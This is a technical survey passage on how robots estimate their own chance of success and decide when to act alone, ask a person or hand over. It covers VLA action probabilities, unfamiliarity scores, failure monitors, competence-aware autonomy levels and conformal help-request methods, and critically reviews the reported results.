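A robot can forecast its results by simulation only if it has a model of what each action leads to. Many robots have no such model. Some use a vision-language-action (VLA) policy that turns camera images directly into movements, and others use a neural network to map the surroundings for an ordinary planner. These robots need another basis for their confidence. Researchers have tried the network's own output probabilities, measures of how unfamiliar a scene is, and extra networks that learn from past runs.

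### Why output probabilities need not track success

Some VLA policies, such as OpenVLA, choose each movement from a fixed list of options and compute a probability for every option. A high probability does not show that the task is going well, because the network is trained only to imitate what a demonstrator would do next. Low probabilities can be harmless, as in the earlier example of an arm moving through empty air. Misleadingly high probabilities are more dangerous. After a missed grasp, a policy may move the empty gripper to the plate with probabilities near 100%, because the demonstrators always moved to the plate at that point.

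*CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) measured how well OpenVLA's action probabilities separated failures from successes on simulated household tasks. The AUROC was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li et al., 2026) tested four other summaries of OpenVLA's probabilities. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, was between 49% and 53%, where guessing gives 50%.

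Zollo and Zemel proposed averaging the probabilities over several rewordings of the instruction. When Huang and colleagues tested this and rescaled the results, the calibration error during a task was only 0.028. But the Brier score was 0.165, barely better than the 0.167 from always stating the average success rate for each group of tasks, so the estimates mostly reflected those averages. Each estimate also took 0.71 seconds, about eleven times as long as reading the probabilities once.

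Newer policies often do not provide such probabilities. π0.5, for example, uses flow matching, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a continuous movement.

### Unfamiliar scenes and failing robots

Another approach is to measure how much the current scene differs from anything in the training data. This is useful, but it doesn't measure whether the robot will succeed. Freshly painted green pavement would be unfamiliar to the delivery robot but easy to cross. The robot could also slip on black ice because it looks like the wet pavement the robot has crossed many times.

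Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, show how far apart the two can be. They worked with SmolVLA, a small VLA policy, and stored its internal description, or embedding, of scenes from its training demonstrations. The unfamiliarity of a new scene is then

*u*(*z*) = *k*(*z*, *z*) − *k*(*z*, *Z*)(*K* + λ*I*)⁻¹*k*(*Z*, *z*)

Here *z* is the embedding of the new scene and *Z* contains the stored embeddings. The similarity *k* is 1 for identical scenes and falls towards 0 as scenes get further apart. *K* contains the similarities among the stored scenes, and λ is a small constant. With only one stored scene, at distance *d* from the new one, the formula reduces to about 1 − exp(−*d*²/ℓ²), where ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades. The score is then 0.22 when *d* is half of ℓ, 0.63 when *d* equals ℓ and 0.98 when *d* is twice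 ℓ. The formula does not use information about whether the robot succeeded.

Keller and colleagues changed the starting scenes in 17 ways, such as dimming the lights, moving a camera or rewording the instruction. In general, changes that were easier to detect also reduced the success rate more, with rank correlations between 0.75 and 0.79, but there were large exceptions. Mild image noise raised the unfamiliarity score for the wrist camera but did not reduce the success rate. Some changes that the score detected almost perfectly lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points, while others caused complete failure. Some rearrangements of the objects were only moderately detectable but lowered it by about 40 points.

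The policy also failed unpredictably in familiar scenes. Keller and colleagues ran it three times from each starting position, and after some additional training, about 44% of the variation in results was between runs from the same position. No assessment of the starting scene could have predicted this variation. Within a single task, their best score separated failures from successes with an AUROC of only 0.61.

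Unfamiliarity scores did much better at telling tasks apart. At first the policy had demonstrations for three of the ten tasks. It succeeded 70–88% of the time on those and almost always failed on the other seven. The scores reflected this difference, but the number of demonstrations for each task predicted success at least as well as any of the scores. An unfamiliarity score could therefore warn a dispatcher that the delivery robot has never seen a building site, but it could not be expected to identify the one pavement trip in fifty that will fail.

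This method can show which input is strange. Separate scores for each camera, the instruction and the arm's reported position responded mainly to changes in their own input. These scores did not detect the mismatch when an instruction named objects that were absent from the scene, because the instruction and the scene were each familiar. Scores computed deeper in the network, where it combines its inputs, did detect it.

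### Learning what misleads the cameras

A robot may avoid more failures by learning which sights cause errors in its perception, an approach called introspective perception. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021) applied it to a robot that judges distance by comparing images from two cameras. Reflective surfaces and obstacles without texture can cause errors in this method. During training, the robot also carried a depth camera, which showed where its distance estimates were wrong. A network could then learn, without human labelling, to mark the parts of an image likely to produce such errors.

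A robot can misjudge the distance to a ceiling and still drive safely, so two further networks predict whether the marked regions will make it fail. One takes the whole image with everything outside those regions masked, which keeps it from memorising the training site. The other processes each marked patch separately. The robot accepts a warning only if both networks predict a failure. Training both networks requires a record of real failures, which a human operator signalled by intervening.

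The robot plans on a map of places joined by paths. Each path has a travel time and a probability for each type of failure, and before the first trip every path has the same small failure probability. The robot stores each probability *p* as log odds, *l* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and updates it after an observation *zₜ*:

*lₜ* = ln[*p*(*f* | *zₜ*) / (1 − *p*(*f* | *zₜ*))] + *lₜ₋₁* − *l*₀

Here *p*(*f* | *zₜ*) is the failure probability that the networks infer from the camera images, and *l*₀ is the starting value. The planner then looks for the route with the lowest expected cost, including the time needed to recover from failures. The robot can learn to avoid a glass wall by sight, without first driving into it.

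Suppose the starting probability is 1%, and the estimate from images taken on one pass along a path is 30%. The updated probability is then 30%. A second pass with the same estimate raises it to 95%, because the rule treats the two passes as independent evidence and multiplies the odds by about 42 each time. Two passes by the same glass wall in the same light are hardly independent, so the probabilities can become too extreme. Rabiee and colleagues tested whether these probabilities led to good routes, but not whether they were calibrated.

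An earlier method counts a robot's past failures on each path, so the robot has to fail somewhere before it learns to avoid the place. In a comparison with introspective perception, each method controlled a simulated car for 100 tasks in a town not used in training. The car completed 97% of the tasks with introspective perception and 83% with the earlier method. The reported counts imply 3 failures against 17, a reduction of more than 80%.

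The real-robot test used a four-wheeled Husky at an indoor site that was also new to it. The robot completed all ten tasks. It avoided all eight failures that the researchers counted as avoidable, five of them catastrophic, while the earlier method avoided four. This is encouraging, but ten successes in ten tasks are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

Rabiee and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier to predict failures from raw images. It did about as well as introspective perception in the training environment but much worse in the new one. Blank and shiny surfaces can cause failures in any building, so learning to recognise them in one building helps a network predict failures in others. The remaining errors mostly involved causes of failure that looked very different from the training examples.

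### Monitors trained on past runs

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy has no separate perception stage to examine, but its internal signals contain information about how a task is going, and a monitor can read them while the robot works.

FAIL-Detect, which Xu, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2025, learns only from successful runs, so it doesn't require collecting failures, which can be expensive or dangerous on a real robot. One of its scores, LogpZO, uses a model of how common the current observation is among successful runs, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score crosses a conformal threshold. But a monitor trained only on successes can measure only how much a run differs from them, and as with any unfamiliarity score, a large difference doesn't always mean the run will fail.

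SAFE, a failure detector that Gu, Ju and colleagues introduced in 2025, learns from both successful and failed runs. It feeds the policy's internal features into a small network that outputs a failure score at every step. It sets its alarm threshold by conformal prediction from successful runs, which limits false alarms but not missed failures.

Park and colleagues compared both kinds of monitor with their own, Hide-and-Seek, on tasks included in the training data and on new tasks. The table gives balanced accuracy for each, in that order. The SAFE column shows the version of SAFE, of the two, that performed better overall.

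| Policy and setting | LogpZO | SAFE | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 66%, 55% | 82%, 78% | 85%, 83% |
| π0, simulated | 79%, 68% | 87%, 80% | 89%, 89% |
| π0.5, simulated | 62%, 67% | 79%, 64% | 86%, 71% |
| π0.5, real arm, cubes | 70%, 66% | 99%, 80% | 97%, 91% |
| π0.5, real arm, kitchen | 90%, 84% | 78%, 88% | 97%, 97% |

Learning from failures usually helps, and SAFE beats LogpZO on new tasks in four of the five settings. However, Park and colleagues also gave failure examples to the unfamiliarity methods to make the comparison fairer, so it doesn't strictly compare monitors that have failure data with monitors that don't. The results also vary a good deal between tasks. SAFE's accuracy falls from 99% on familiar cube tasks to 80% on new ones, and its other version reaches only 60% on new kitchen tasks.

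People usually record only whether a whole run succeeded, so SAFE labels every step of a failed run as a failure, including the steps that went well. Hide-and-Seek also uses these run-level labels, but it requires the highest score in a failed run to exceed the highest score in a successful one by a margin. It also finds the moment when a failed run's score rises most sharply, and pushes the average score after that moment above the average before it. With everything else equal, this improved balanced accuracy by about 19 percentage points over giving every step in a run the same label.

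*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) labels a different part of the run as failing. Its monitor, VLA-TuG, discards everything after the moment of failure and labels all the earlier steps as failing, even the ones that went well. In one set of simulated tasks, other ways of labelling reduced the monitor's performance by 24–50% on average, and concentrating on the steps after the failure was the worst option. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Park and colleagues' main measure counts an alarm at any point in the run, while Podolinsky and colleagues count only alarms that come no later than the failure. A monitor can therefore do well on the first measure by recognising failures that have already happened, when it is too late to prevent them.

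### VLAConf

A monitor's score can rank runs by risk without being a probability of success. Huang and colleagues' VLAConf system produces such a probability in two stages, and it works with policies such as π0.5 that don't provide action probabilities.

The first stage estimates how often something like the current situation occurred in successful demonstrations. It does this by asking a network to predict coin flips. Each step of each demonstration receives 64 random values of +1 or −1, and the network learns to output those values from the policy's internal features at that step. If a situation occurred only once, the network can memorise its values. If it occurred many times with different random values, the best the network can do is output their average, which is close to zero. For a situation that occurred *n* times, the average squared output is expected to be

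E[‖*q*‖²/64] = 1/*n*

The output is 1 for a situation that occurred once in the demonstrations and 0.01 for one that occurred 100 times, so a large output indicates a rare situation. The formula is undefined for situations that never occurred in the demonstrations, and the score then depends on how the network generalises.

The network also uses information about how far the task has progressed. An open gripper is normal before a grasp but suggests a problem after the arm has lifted something. Without this information, the Brier score was worse in nearly every comparison.

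The second stage takes the average or the highest score *u* so far and converts it into a probability:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(α*u* − β))

Huang and colleagues fit α and β to runs with known results. In the main test of π0.5, each group of tasks had 50 such runs, of which only about five failed. The method assumes that a situation with more support among successful demonstrations is more likely to end in success. Keller and colleagues found that this link between familiarity and success exists but is loose.

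The table compares VLAConf with simpler predictors on simulated tasks, using estimates made halfway through each run.

| Predictor | Calibration error | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant success rate | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression on the same policy's features | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
| DeepSVDD, trained on successes only | 0.057 | 0.096 | 0.571 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

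VLAConf has the worst calibration error of the four but by far the best discrimination, which gives it the best Brier score overall.

However, "halfway" through a successful run means half the time until the robot first succeeded, which nobody knows until the run is over. If the halfway point of a failed run, which has no first success, is half of the full time limit, the monitor scores it over a longer period, and its highest score will tend to be higher for that reason alone. The AUROC of 0.876 may therefore be too high. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these are retrospective results rather than estimates of live performance.

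Huang and colleagues next tested VLAConf under changed conditions, including the altered tasks of LIBERO-Plus. For OpenVLA-OFT, VLAConf's Brier score averaged 0.033 during the LIBERO-Plus runs, far better than the 0.175 of the method that rewords instructions. Before the runs began, VLAConf scored 0.173, the same score as always predicting the success rate for each type of change. VLAConf therefore became informative only once the robot was moving, which is too late for a dispatcher choosing between a robot and a courier.

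Even self-assessments made during a run were sometimes confidently wrong. With reworded instructions, π0.5 still succeeded 97% of the time, but the logarithmic loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, was six times as high for assessments made during the runs as for those made before them.

The physical test had 151 trials on a Franka arm. The robot put a cup on a table in 48 of 50 trials, put a toy duck in a cooker in 43 of 53 and folded a towel in 24 of 48. VLAConf's Brier scores were 0.053, 0.155 and 0.271. Predicting each task's final success rate on every trial would have scored 0.038, 0.153 and 0.25, slightly better on all three. The comparison is a little unfair because those rates are known only after the trials. But Huang and colleagues give no AUROC for these trials, so the results do not show that VLAConf can separate successes from failures on a real robot.

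They also tested whether its confidence could identify which runs needed help. In 300 simulated runs of π0.5, a more capable policy took over briefly when confidence was low, then handed control back.

| Runs that received help | Success with VLAConf choosing |
|---|---|
| None | 88.7% |
| 10% | 94.7% |
| 20% | 94.3% |
| 30% | 92.0% |
| All | 92.3% |

Helping 30 runs produced 18 more successes, compared with only three more from helping 27 runs chosen at random. DeepSVDD also did well, reaching 93.0% with help on 10% of runs, and the uncertainty ranges of the two methods overlap.

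Help on more runs did not raise success further, and success was lower with help on 30% of runs than on 10%. The decline may be partly due to chance, but an interruption could also disturb a run that was going well. The stronger policy succeeded 97.7% of the time when it did the whole task itself, so its skill was not the main limit on success.

This test was also retrospective. The researchers recorded all 300 runs without help, then ranked them by their highest risk score to select exactly 10%. A deployed robot would have to set its risk threshold in advance, and might then ask for help on 3% of runs one day and 40% the next.

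### Training the policy to report on itself

Instead of adding a monitor, Godwin changed OpenVLA so that its own action probabilities would reflect its chance of success. The policy chooses seven values for each movement, and its confidence *c* is the average probability of the seven chosen options. Training uses pairs of moments from the same task, one from a successful run and one from a failed run, at about the same fraction of the way through. For each pair, the loss is

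[max(0, 0.2 − *c*(success) + *c*(failure))]²

The loss is zero once confidence in the successful run is at least 0.2 higher than in the failed one. If the two values are 0.7 and 0.6, the loss is 0.01 and training pushes them further apart.

On 100 test runs, CalVLA raised the AUROC from 0.45 to 0.74. Task success fell from 58% to an average of 55% across three training attempts (58, 54 and 53 successful runs). The samples are too small to show that the method makes the robot worse, but it plausibly could, because it changes probabilities that are used both to measure confidence and to choose movements. A failed run can contain good early movements, and the training may discourage those along with the bad ones.

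Godwin trained a simpler alternative, a linear probe that predicts failure from a weighted sum of the policy's internal features. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.64 and could not affect the robot's success rate because it does not change the policy. CalVLA's AUROC was 0.10 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.20 for the difference, so it remains unclear whether changing the policy is worth the risk. Godwin did not test calibration or alarms, and the training data included examples from every test task.

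Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *LM-X*, built self-assessment into a policy from the start. They trained LM-X on recordings of real robots that ran to over 20,000 hours, more than 1,000 of them from failed attempts. Alongside its movements, it outputs an estimate of progress, a forecast of the movements up to the next milestone and a variance σ² for the current command. For an error *e* between the predicted motion and the one in the data, the loss for a single value is essentially

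*e*²/(2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

The training loss divides the squared error *e*² by the predicted variance σ² and adds a term that grows with the variance, so a variance that is too small or too large raises the loss. The loss is lowest when σ² = *e*², so the network learns to predict the typical size of its errors.

Lou and colleagues found no conflict between self-assessment and performance. On five simulated tasks, a version that learned only movements succeeded 63.6% of the time. Adding the extra outputs later raised this to 72.8%, and learning them together with the movements raised it to 79.6%. The extra outputs here also guide the robot's movements, which may explain why the result differs from CalVLA's.

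Pretraining on the full data also lengthened the average warning before a failure from 0.93 to 1.54 seconds. A delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres a second would cover about 2.3 metres in that time. It could probably stop, but a remote operator would barely have time to look at the screen. Lou and colleagues leave it to future work to trigger a recovery from these signals. They also caution that the variance does not isolate uncertainty that comes from gaps in what the policy has learned, or certify that the policy is safe in unfamiliar conditions.

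### Environments that supplied no calibration data

The hardest test for any of these methods is an environment where nobody has yet recorded which runs succeed. Huang and colleagues did not test VLAConf in one. They refitted α and β for each group of altered tasks, using results from that group, so VLAConf's good scores under changed conditions show what is possible after local trials. An earlier section described a predictor that was moved from simulation to a real arm without such an adjustment and did worse than always reporting 50%.

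In 14 runs on 218 simulated tasks, Podolinsky and colleagues trained and calibrated monitors on some tasks and tested them on the rest. Some runs held out the same tasks, so there were only ten different sets of new tasks. Each monitor's score is the share of failures it caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Raising alarms at random at the start of the robot's attempts would score 20%. When the new tasks required a skill absent from training, VLA-TuG's score fell from 68% on familiar tasks to 39%, and SAFE's from 63% to 30%. A monitor that measured whether a step was closer to past failures or past successes had the best score on familiar tasks, 71%, but scored 16% on these new tasks, worse than random alarms.

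The drop also appeared on a real arm. In tests on eight tabletop tasks, with one held out each time, VLA-TuG scored 48% on familiar tasks and 26% on new ones, and SAFE scored 45% and 25%. Both did only a little better than chance on a new task. Park and colleagues got much better results on their own arm, but did not require the alarm to come before the failure.

False-alarm limits were also unreliable. A standard conformal threshold is supposed to limit the share of successful runs that trigger an alarm. Podolinsky and colleagues compared it with a stricter method called Learn then Test, which searches for a threshold that limits false alarms and catches a stated share of failures in time. If the calibration data cannot support both requirements with 90% confidence, the method returns no threshold. The table shows in how many runs the false-alarm limit held on new tasks.

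| False-alarm limit | Standard threshold | Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 of 14 | no threshold given |
| 20% | 3 of 14 | 5 of 7 |
| 30% | 0 of 14 | 6 of 7 |
| 50% | 0 of 14 | 4 of 10 |

With false alarms limited to 20%, the standard threshold raised alarms on 37% of successful runs. Learn then Test did better, partly because it raised alarms less readily. It caught 37% of failures in time, compared with 62% for the standard threshold. It also gave a threshold in only half of the cases, which may have been the easier ones. When it gives none, the operator learns before the robot starts work that the monitor cannot meet the requested limit, which is still useful. Neither method has any guarantee on new tasks, because the new runs are not exchangeable with the old ones.

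Podolinsky and colleagues calculate that at least 71% of alarms will be correct if the system catches at least 35% of failures and raises false alarms on at most 20% of successful runs. But more than half of the runs in their data failed, and false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms where failures are rarer. On the delivery robot's pavements, the same two limits would guarantee only that at least about 3% of alarms are correct.

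Most tests on new tasks keep the same robot, cameras and workspace, so they provide little evidence about new places or damaged hardware. Keller and colleagues did test a hardware fault in simulation, in which the arm reported a position 3 centimetres from its true one. Two scores for the policy as a whole detected the error with AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.62, while a separate score based only on the reported position detected it every time. A monitor that combines everything into one number can therefore miss a fault that a narrower check would catch.

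Rabiee and colleagues provide the best evidence of useful self-assessment in a new place, because their robots avoided failures at sites that had supplied no training data. Their method detects a specific cause of failure, surfaces that produce errors in stereo depth measurements, and those surfaces look much the same in different buildings. It would not help with failures that happen even when the depth measurements are correct. For example, a delivery robot might measure the distance to a loose cable accurately and still get its wheels caught in it.

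## Deciding when to act alone, ask or hand over

A robot's confidence is only useful once a rule uses it to decide whether the robot should act alone, ask a person something, or hand over the task. Huang and colleagues picked the runs that needed help after recording them all, but a robot at work has to decide during the task. It will sometimes call for help it doesn't need and sometimes carry on when it should have called.

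With perfect recognition of building sites, the delivery robot averages a value of 0.74 a trip. If it instead wrongly calls a courier on 5% of pavement trips and drives into 10% of building sites without noticing, pavement trips average 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.785, and building site trips average 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.15. The overall average falls to 0.8 × 0.785 + 0.2 × 0.15, or about 0.66 a trip.

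Missed building sites cause most of the loss. They happen on 2% of all trips and account for an average loss of 0.07 per trip, while needless calls happen on 4% and account for 0.012. The robot could miss up to about 33% of building sites before doing worse than a courier who makes every delivery. If it missed 10%, it could call needlessly on about 70% of pavement trips before doing worse than the courier.

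The threshold also depends on what handing over is worth at that moment. The robot should act alone when its chance of success exceeds (9 + *h*)/10, where *h* is the value of handing over. At the depot, where a courier's trip is worth 0.5, the threshold is 95%. If the robot is already halfway across town and the courier has to fetch the parcel, *h* might be 0, which would lower the threshold to 90%. With the error rates above, the robot would still average 0.55 a trip if every handover were worth nothing.

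### When a question is worth its cost

A question is often cheaper than a handover. The robot could send the dispatcher a picture and ask whether the way ahead is a building site. Suppose this costs 0.05 and the answer is always right. If *x* is the probability that the robot is facing a building site, its three choices are worth:

- act alone: 0.8(1 − *x*) − 3*x* = 0.8 − 3.8*x*
- ask: 0.8(1 − *x*) + 0.5*x* − 0.05 = 0.75 − 0.3*x*
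- hand over: 0.5

The robot should act alone when *x* is below 1.4%, ask when it is between 1.4% and 83%, and hand over when it is above 83%. If the dispatcher overlooks one building site in ten, the value of asking falls to 0.75 − 0.65*x*, and the robot should start handing over at 38% instead of 83%. Even if the dispatcher is never wrong, the robot should never ask when the act of asking takes more than about 0.28 off the value of the outcome.

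*Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) describes a planner that makes this kind of comparison for a robot looking for an object a person has described. The planner searches ahead through sequences of actions and questions, and compares how much each would reduce the robot's uncertainty with the effort it would take.

### Four levels of autonomy

The competence-aware systems of Basich and colleagues choose between four arrangements. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) describes these systems at greater length, using a simulated car that incurs the penalties in the last column.

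| Level | Arrangement | Feedback the robot can receive | Cost to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No autonomy | The person does the action | None | 10 |
| 1. Verified | The robot needs approval before it acts | Approval or disapproval | 2 |
| 2. Supervised | The robot acts while a person watches, ready to take over | Override or nothing | 1 |
| 3. Unsupervised | The robot acts alone | Usually nothing | 0 |

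The robot plans with a Markov decision process in which each choice pairs an action with a level of autonomy. An *autonomy profile* lists the levels the robot may use for each action in each situation. For example, the profile might rule out a car driving itself near a school or handing control to a drowsy driver. A *feedback profile* holds the robot's estimates of how the person will respond. The robot first treats every response as equally likely, then updates its estimates as responses come in.

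These estimates enter the robot's predictions directly. Under supervision, the probability of reaching a state *s′* is

P(no override) × P(*s′* if the robot acts) + P(override) × P(*s′* if the person takes over)

At the verified level, disapproval leaves the robot where it was, and it has to choose something else.

An override adds 10 to the simulated car's penalty, so the expected penalty under supervision is 1 plus 10 times the chance of an override. Leaving aside penalties for the driving itself, this is lower than the penalty for full human control whenever the chance is below 90%. If the car learns that its supervisor overrides a certain manoeuvre only 5% of the time, its expected penalty is 1.5 under supervision and zero if it acts alone. This gives it a reason to seek a higher level of autonomy, but it may propose only a level next to one it already has, and it must get the person's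 permission before trying it. Basich and colleagues call this gated exploration. They prove that if a robot starts with only levels its supervisor would allow, it will never acquire one the supervisor would refuse.

They also prove that, given unlimited time, the robot will settle on the cheapest level for every action in every situation. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The supervisor's responses to a given action in a given situation follow fixed probabilities.
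- The robot keeps trying every action in every situation.
- The supervisor would allow the best level, and every level on the way to it.
- The robot stops experimenting once more feedback is unlikely to change its choices.

The second assumption is a problem in rare environments, since a robot that works on one frozen building site a year gets feedback about such sites only once a year. The first assumption is doubtful while supervisors are still learning what the robot can do. Basich and colleagues reply that supervisors' responses should become consistent as they watch the robot work, provided its abilities stay the same. A software update would break that condition, and a change of shift might too, because the theory covers a single supervisor.

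Basich and colleagues' delivery robot learned quickly in simulation. They tested it on a campus with pedestrian crossings and coloured doors. The meaning of the colours changed from building to building, and the robot had to learn it from feedback. On its first run, it asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions. By the 150th run of the same delivery, it asked for none, took 87.5% of its actions alone and left the other 12.5% to the person. It needed about 275 responses to reach nearly the best level of autonomy throughout that delivery, and about 375 to do so across the campus when the start and destination changed every time.

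The simulated car drove on a map based on Amherst, Massachusetts. On a fixed route, it improved within 40 feedback signals and clearly beat a car that always drove under supervision. It also learned to go around the busy town centre, where it would have needed a lot of help. In a second simulation, the car had to pass an obstacle by driving in the oncoming lane. It took just over 100 signals to settle on the best levels.

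All the supervisors were programs. The car on the Amherst map needed roughly twice as many signals when its supervisor responded correctly 80% of the time as when it did so 90% or 100% of the time. In the map simulation, a simulated person who took over always completed the manoeuvre. The results therefore show that a robot can learn when a dependable supervisor will step in, but not how it would perform with one who steps in too late.

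### A robot as competent as its supervisor believes

Basich and colleagues define "competence" as the most efficient level of autonomy for an action in a given situation, assuming perfect knowledge of how the supervisor would respond. Competence in this sense depends on the supervisor as well as the robot, and they accept that such a system is "only as competent as the human authority believes it to be".

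If a nervous dispatcher overrides 95% of pavement trips, the costs in the table put supervision at 1 + 9.5 = 10.5, which is more than the 10 for full human control. The delivery robot would then learn to hand over every pavement trip, although it succeeds on 98% of them. If a dispatcher never intervened at building sites, supervision there would cost 1 and acting alone would cost nothing, so the robot would ask to cross building sites unsupervised, and this dispatcher would probably agree. The robot's own model might still predict the failures, but Basich and colleagues assume that this model is accurate wherever the supervisor allows the robot to act. If it isn't, learning from feedback makes the dispatcher's overreliance permanent.

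The definition has advantages when the supervisor knows more than the robot. Basich and colleagues give the examples of black ice on a pavement and an obstacle hidden by fog, both of which the robot's sensors may miss. The robot can respect a limit without knowing the reason for it, and nobody has to pick an arbitrary success rate that counts as competent. But a company using this method would still need success rates from trials in each environment to find out whether its supervisors were right.

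Supervisors may also respond to features that the robot's model leaves out. For example, a robot may be able to open doors by pushing but not by pulling, yet have a model that does not distinguish the two. If a supervisor consistently approves only push doors, the approvals and refusals look random to the robot, and it learns to leave doors to people. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the robot look for situations in which it cannot predict any response with confidence, then check whether something its sensors record but its model ignores, such as the size of a door, would explain the responses. If so, the robot adds that feature to its model.

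The remedy worked for several kinds of supervisor in later simulations by Basich and colleagues. One supervisor took over in bad weather, another when a car was waiting behind, and a third when the self-driving car was slow to pass. In the obstacle simulation, the self-driving car reached the best level of autonomy in all or nearly all the situations it visited, with fewer than 50 feedback signals. Without the remedy, it handed over control in many situations that it could have managed.

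However, predicting overrides more accurately does not always give a better estimate of what the robot can do. The supervisor who took over because of the car behind was responding to social pressure, not danger. Supervisors also differ, so what a robot learns from one may be wrong for another. When two safety drivers tested a prototype car, one feature of the situation correlated with one type of override at 0.29 for the first driver and −0.04 for the second.

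### Asking when several actions remain plausible

Robots that take spoken or written instructions have another reason to ask, because they may not know what the person wants. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls on the counter, the robot could be good at moving both and still choose the metal one. KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built for robots that plan with a language model, deals with this by turning the next step into a multiple-choice question:

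1. The language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model picks an answer, and the probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option.
3. The robot keeps every option whose confidence reaches a conformal threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose from those that remain.

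Suppose the threshold is 20%. If the model gives 50% to the plastic bowl and 30% to the metal one, both are above the threshold, so the robot asks. If the person had said "the plastic bowl" and the model gave that option 90%, the robot would go ahead.

The researchers set the threshold using scenarios in which they have labelled the right option. To be 99% sure of keeping the right option in at least 85% of new scenarios, they need a threshold that keeps it in about 89% of 400 labelled ones. For a plan with several steps, they score each scenario by the step where the model had the least confidence in the right option, so that the guarantee covers the whole plan. Labelling 400 plans took about four hours.

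Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on an arm that sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, with a target of 75%, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. They compared it with a simpler method that adds options, from most to least likely, until their total probability passes a set level.

| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
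| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting, simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | never |

KnowNo needed less help than the simpler method to produce the same share of correct plans. It still asked for help at least once in 92% of the sorting trials, though the researchers had deliberately made the instructions ambiguous. They also replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, a worse model that tended to pick certain letters regardless of the options they labelled. With this model, the share of correct plans in the kitchen tasks stayed at 87%, but requests for help rose from 67% to 86%.

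The robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the kitchen tasks, below the 85% target. The guarantee covers the choice of plan. It assumes that the robot can carry out the plan, that the person always answers correctly, and that the text given to the model describes the scene accurately. KnowNo would be a poor guide for the delivery robot, because that robot has trouble with trenches, not with unclear instructions.

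Later systems reduce needless questions or drop some of these assumptions. *Introspective Planning* (2024), when used with conformal thresholds, asked needless questions less often than KnowNo at the same target success rates and left fewer unsafe options in the set. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses the more serious problem of a robot that understands the instruction but can't do the task. The system draws ten possible movements from the robot's policy, predicts the result of each with a learned model and describes the results in words. A vision-language model then selects the descriptions that fit the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option.

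If only one movement passes the conformal threshold, the robot carries it out. If several options pass, it asks the person what they meant. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks the person to guide the arm and learns from the correction. Separating the last two cases is useful because answering a question takes a person a few seconds, while guiding an arm takes real work. The guarantee still depends on accurate predictions of the results, so an error in the learned model can cause the robot to assign high confidence to a movement that will fail.

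Yuan and colleagues measured the share of each run during which a person had to help. When a real robot arm put a cup in a bin, the share was 6% with their system, 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its policy disagreed. In a harder task, fitting a block into a hole, the shares were 5%, 6% and 26% respectively. The comparison somewhat favours their system because they counted each spoken question as one time step of help, however long the person took to answer.

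They also found that a model that reasoned step by step before answering treated almost everything as ambiguous, and in some cases asked for clarification nearly 100% of the time, so more reasoning does not necessarily make a robot better at judging when to ask.

### Setting the threshold by task failures

A conformal threshold on plans or movements limits one type of error, but the person relying on the robot cares whether the task succeeds. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) chooses the threshold by counting failed tasks. Its system, R2-VLA, works with policies that look up similar demonstrations while they act. At each decision, an added network predicts how far the robot's next movement is from an expert's. If the predicted difference exceeds the threshold, an expert supplies the movement instead.

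To find the threshold, the researchers run complete tasks with each of *K* candidate thresholds, with the expert available to help. If the tolerable failure rate is ε and a candidate fails *F* times in *N* tasks, they calculate

*p* = P(*B* ≤ *F*), where *B* ~ Binomial(*N*, ε)

For each candidate threshold, *p* is the chance of seeing so few failures if the true failure rate were exactly the limit, ε. The method keeps the candidates with *p* at most δ/*K*, where *K* is the number of candidates, then chooses the one that asked for help least often. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate kept meets the limit. For example, with a limit of 20%, 200 tasks, 20 candidates and δ = 5%, a threshold passes only if the robot fails at most 24 times, or 12% of the time. With only one candidate, 30 failures would be acceptable.

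R2-VLA reached the target success rate in 11 of 12 cases, across three policies and four sets of simulated LIBERO tasks. The table shows the average results for one policy, π0-FAST.

| Who decides when to ask | Success | Decisions made by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 62.8% | 0% |
| Ask at random | 65.5% | 49.0% |
| Unfamiliarity of the image | 68.1% | 59.6% |
| Spread of the policy's action probabilities | 70.2% | 59.1% |
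| R2-VLA | 72.0% | 49.0% |

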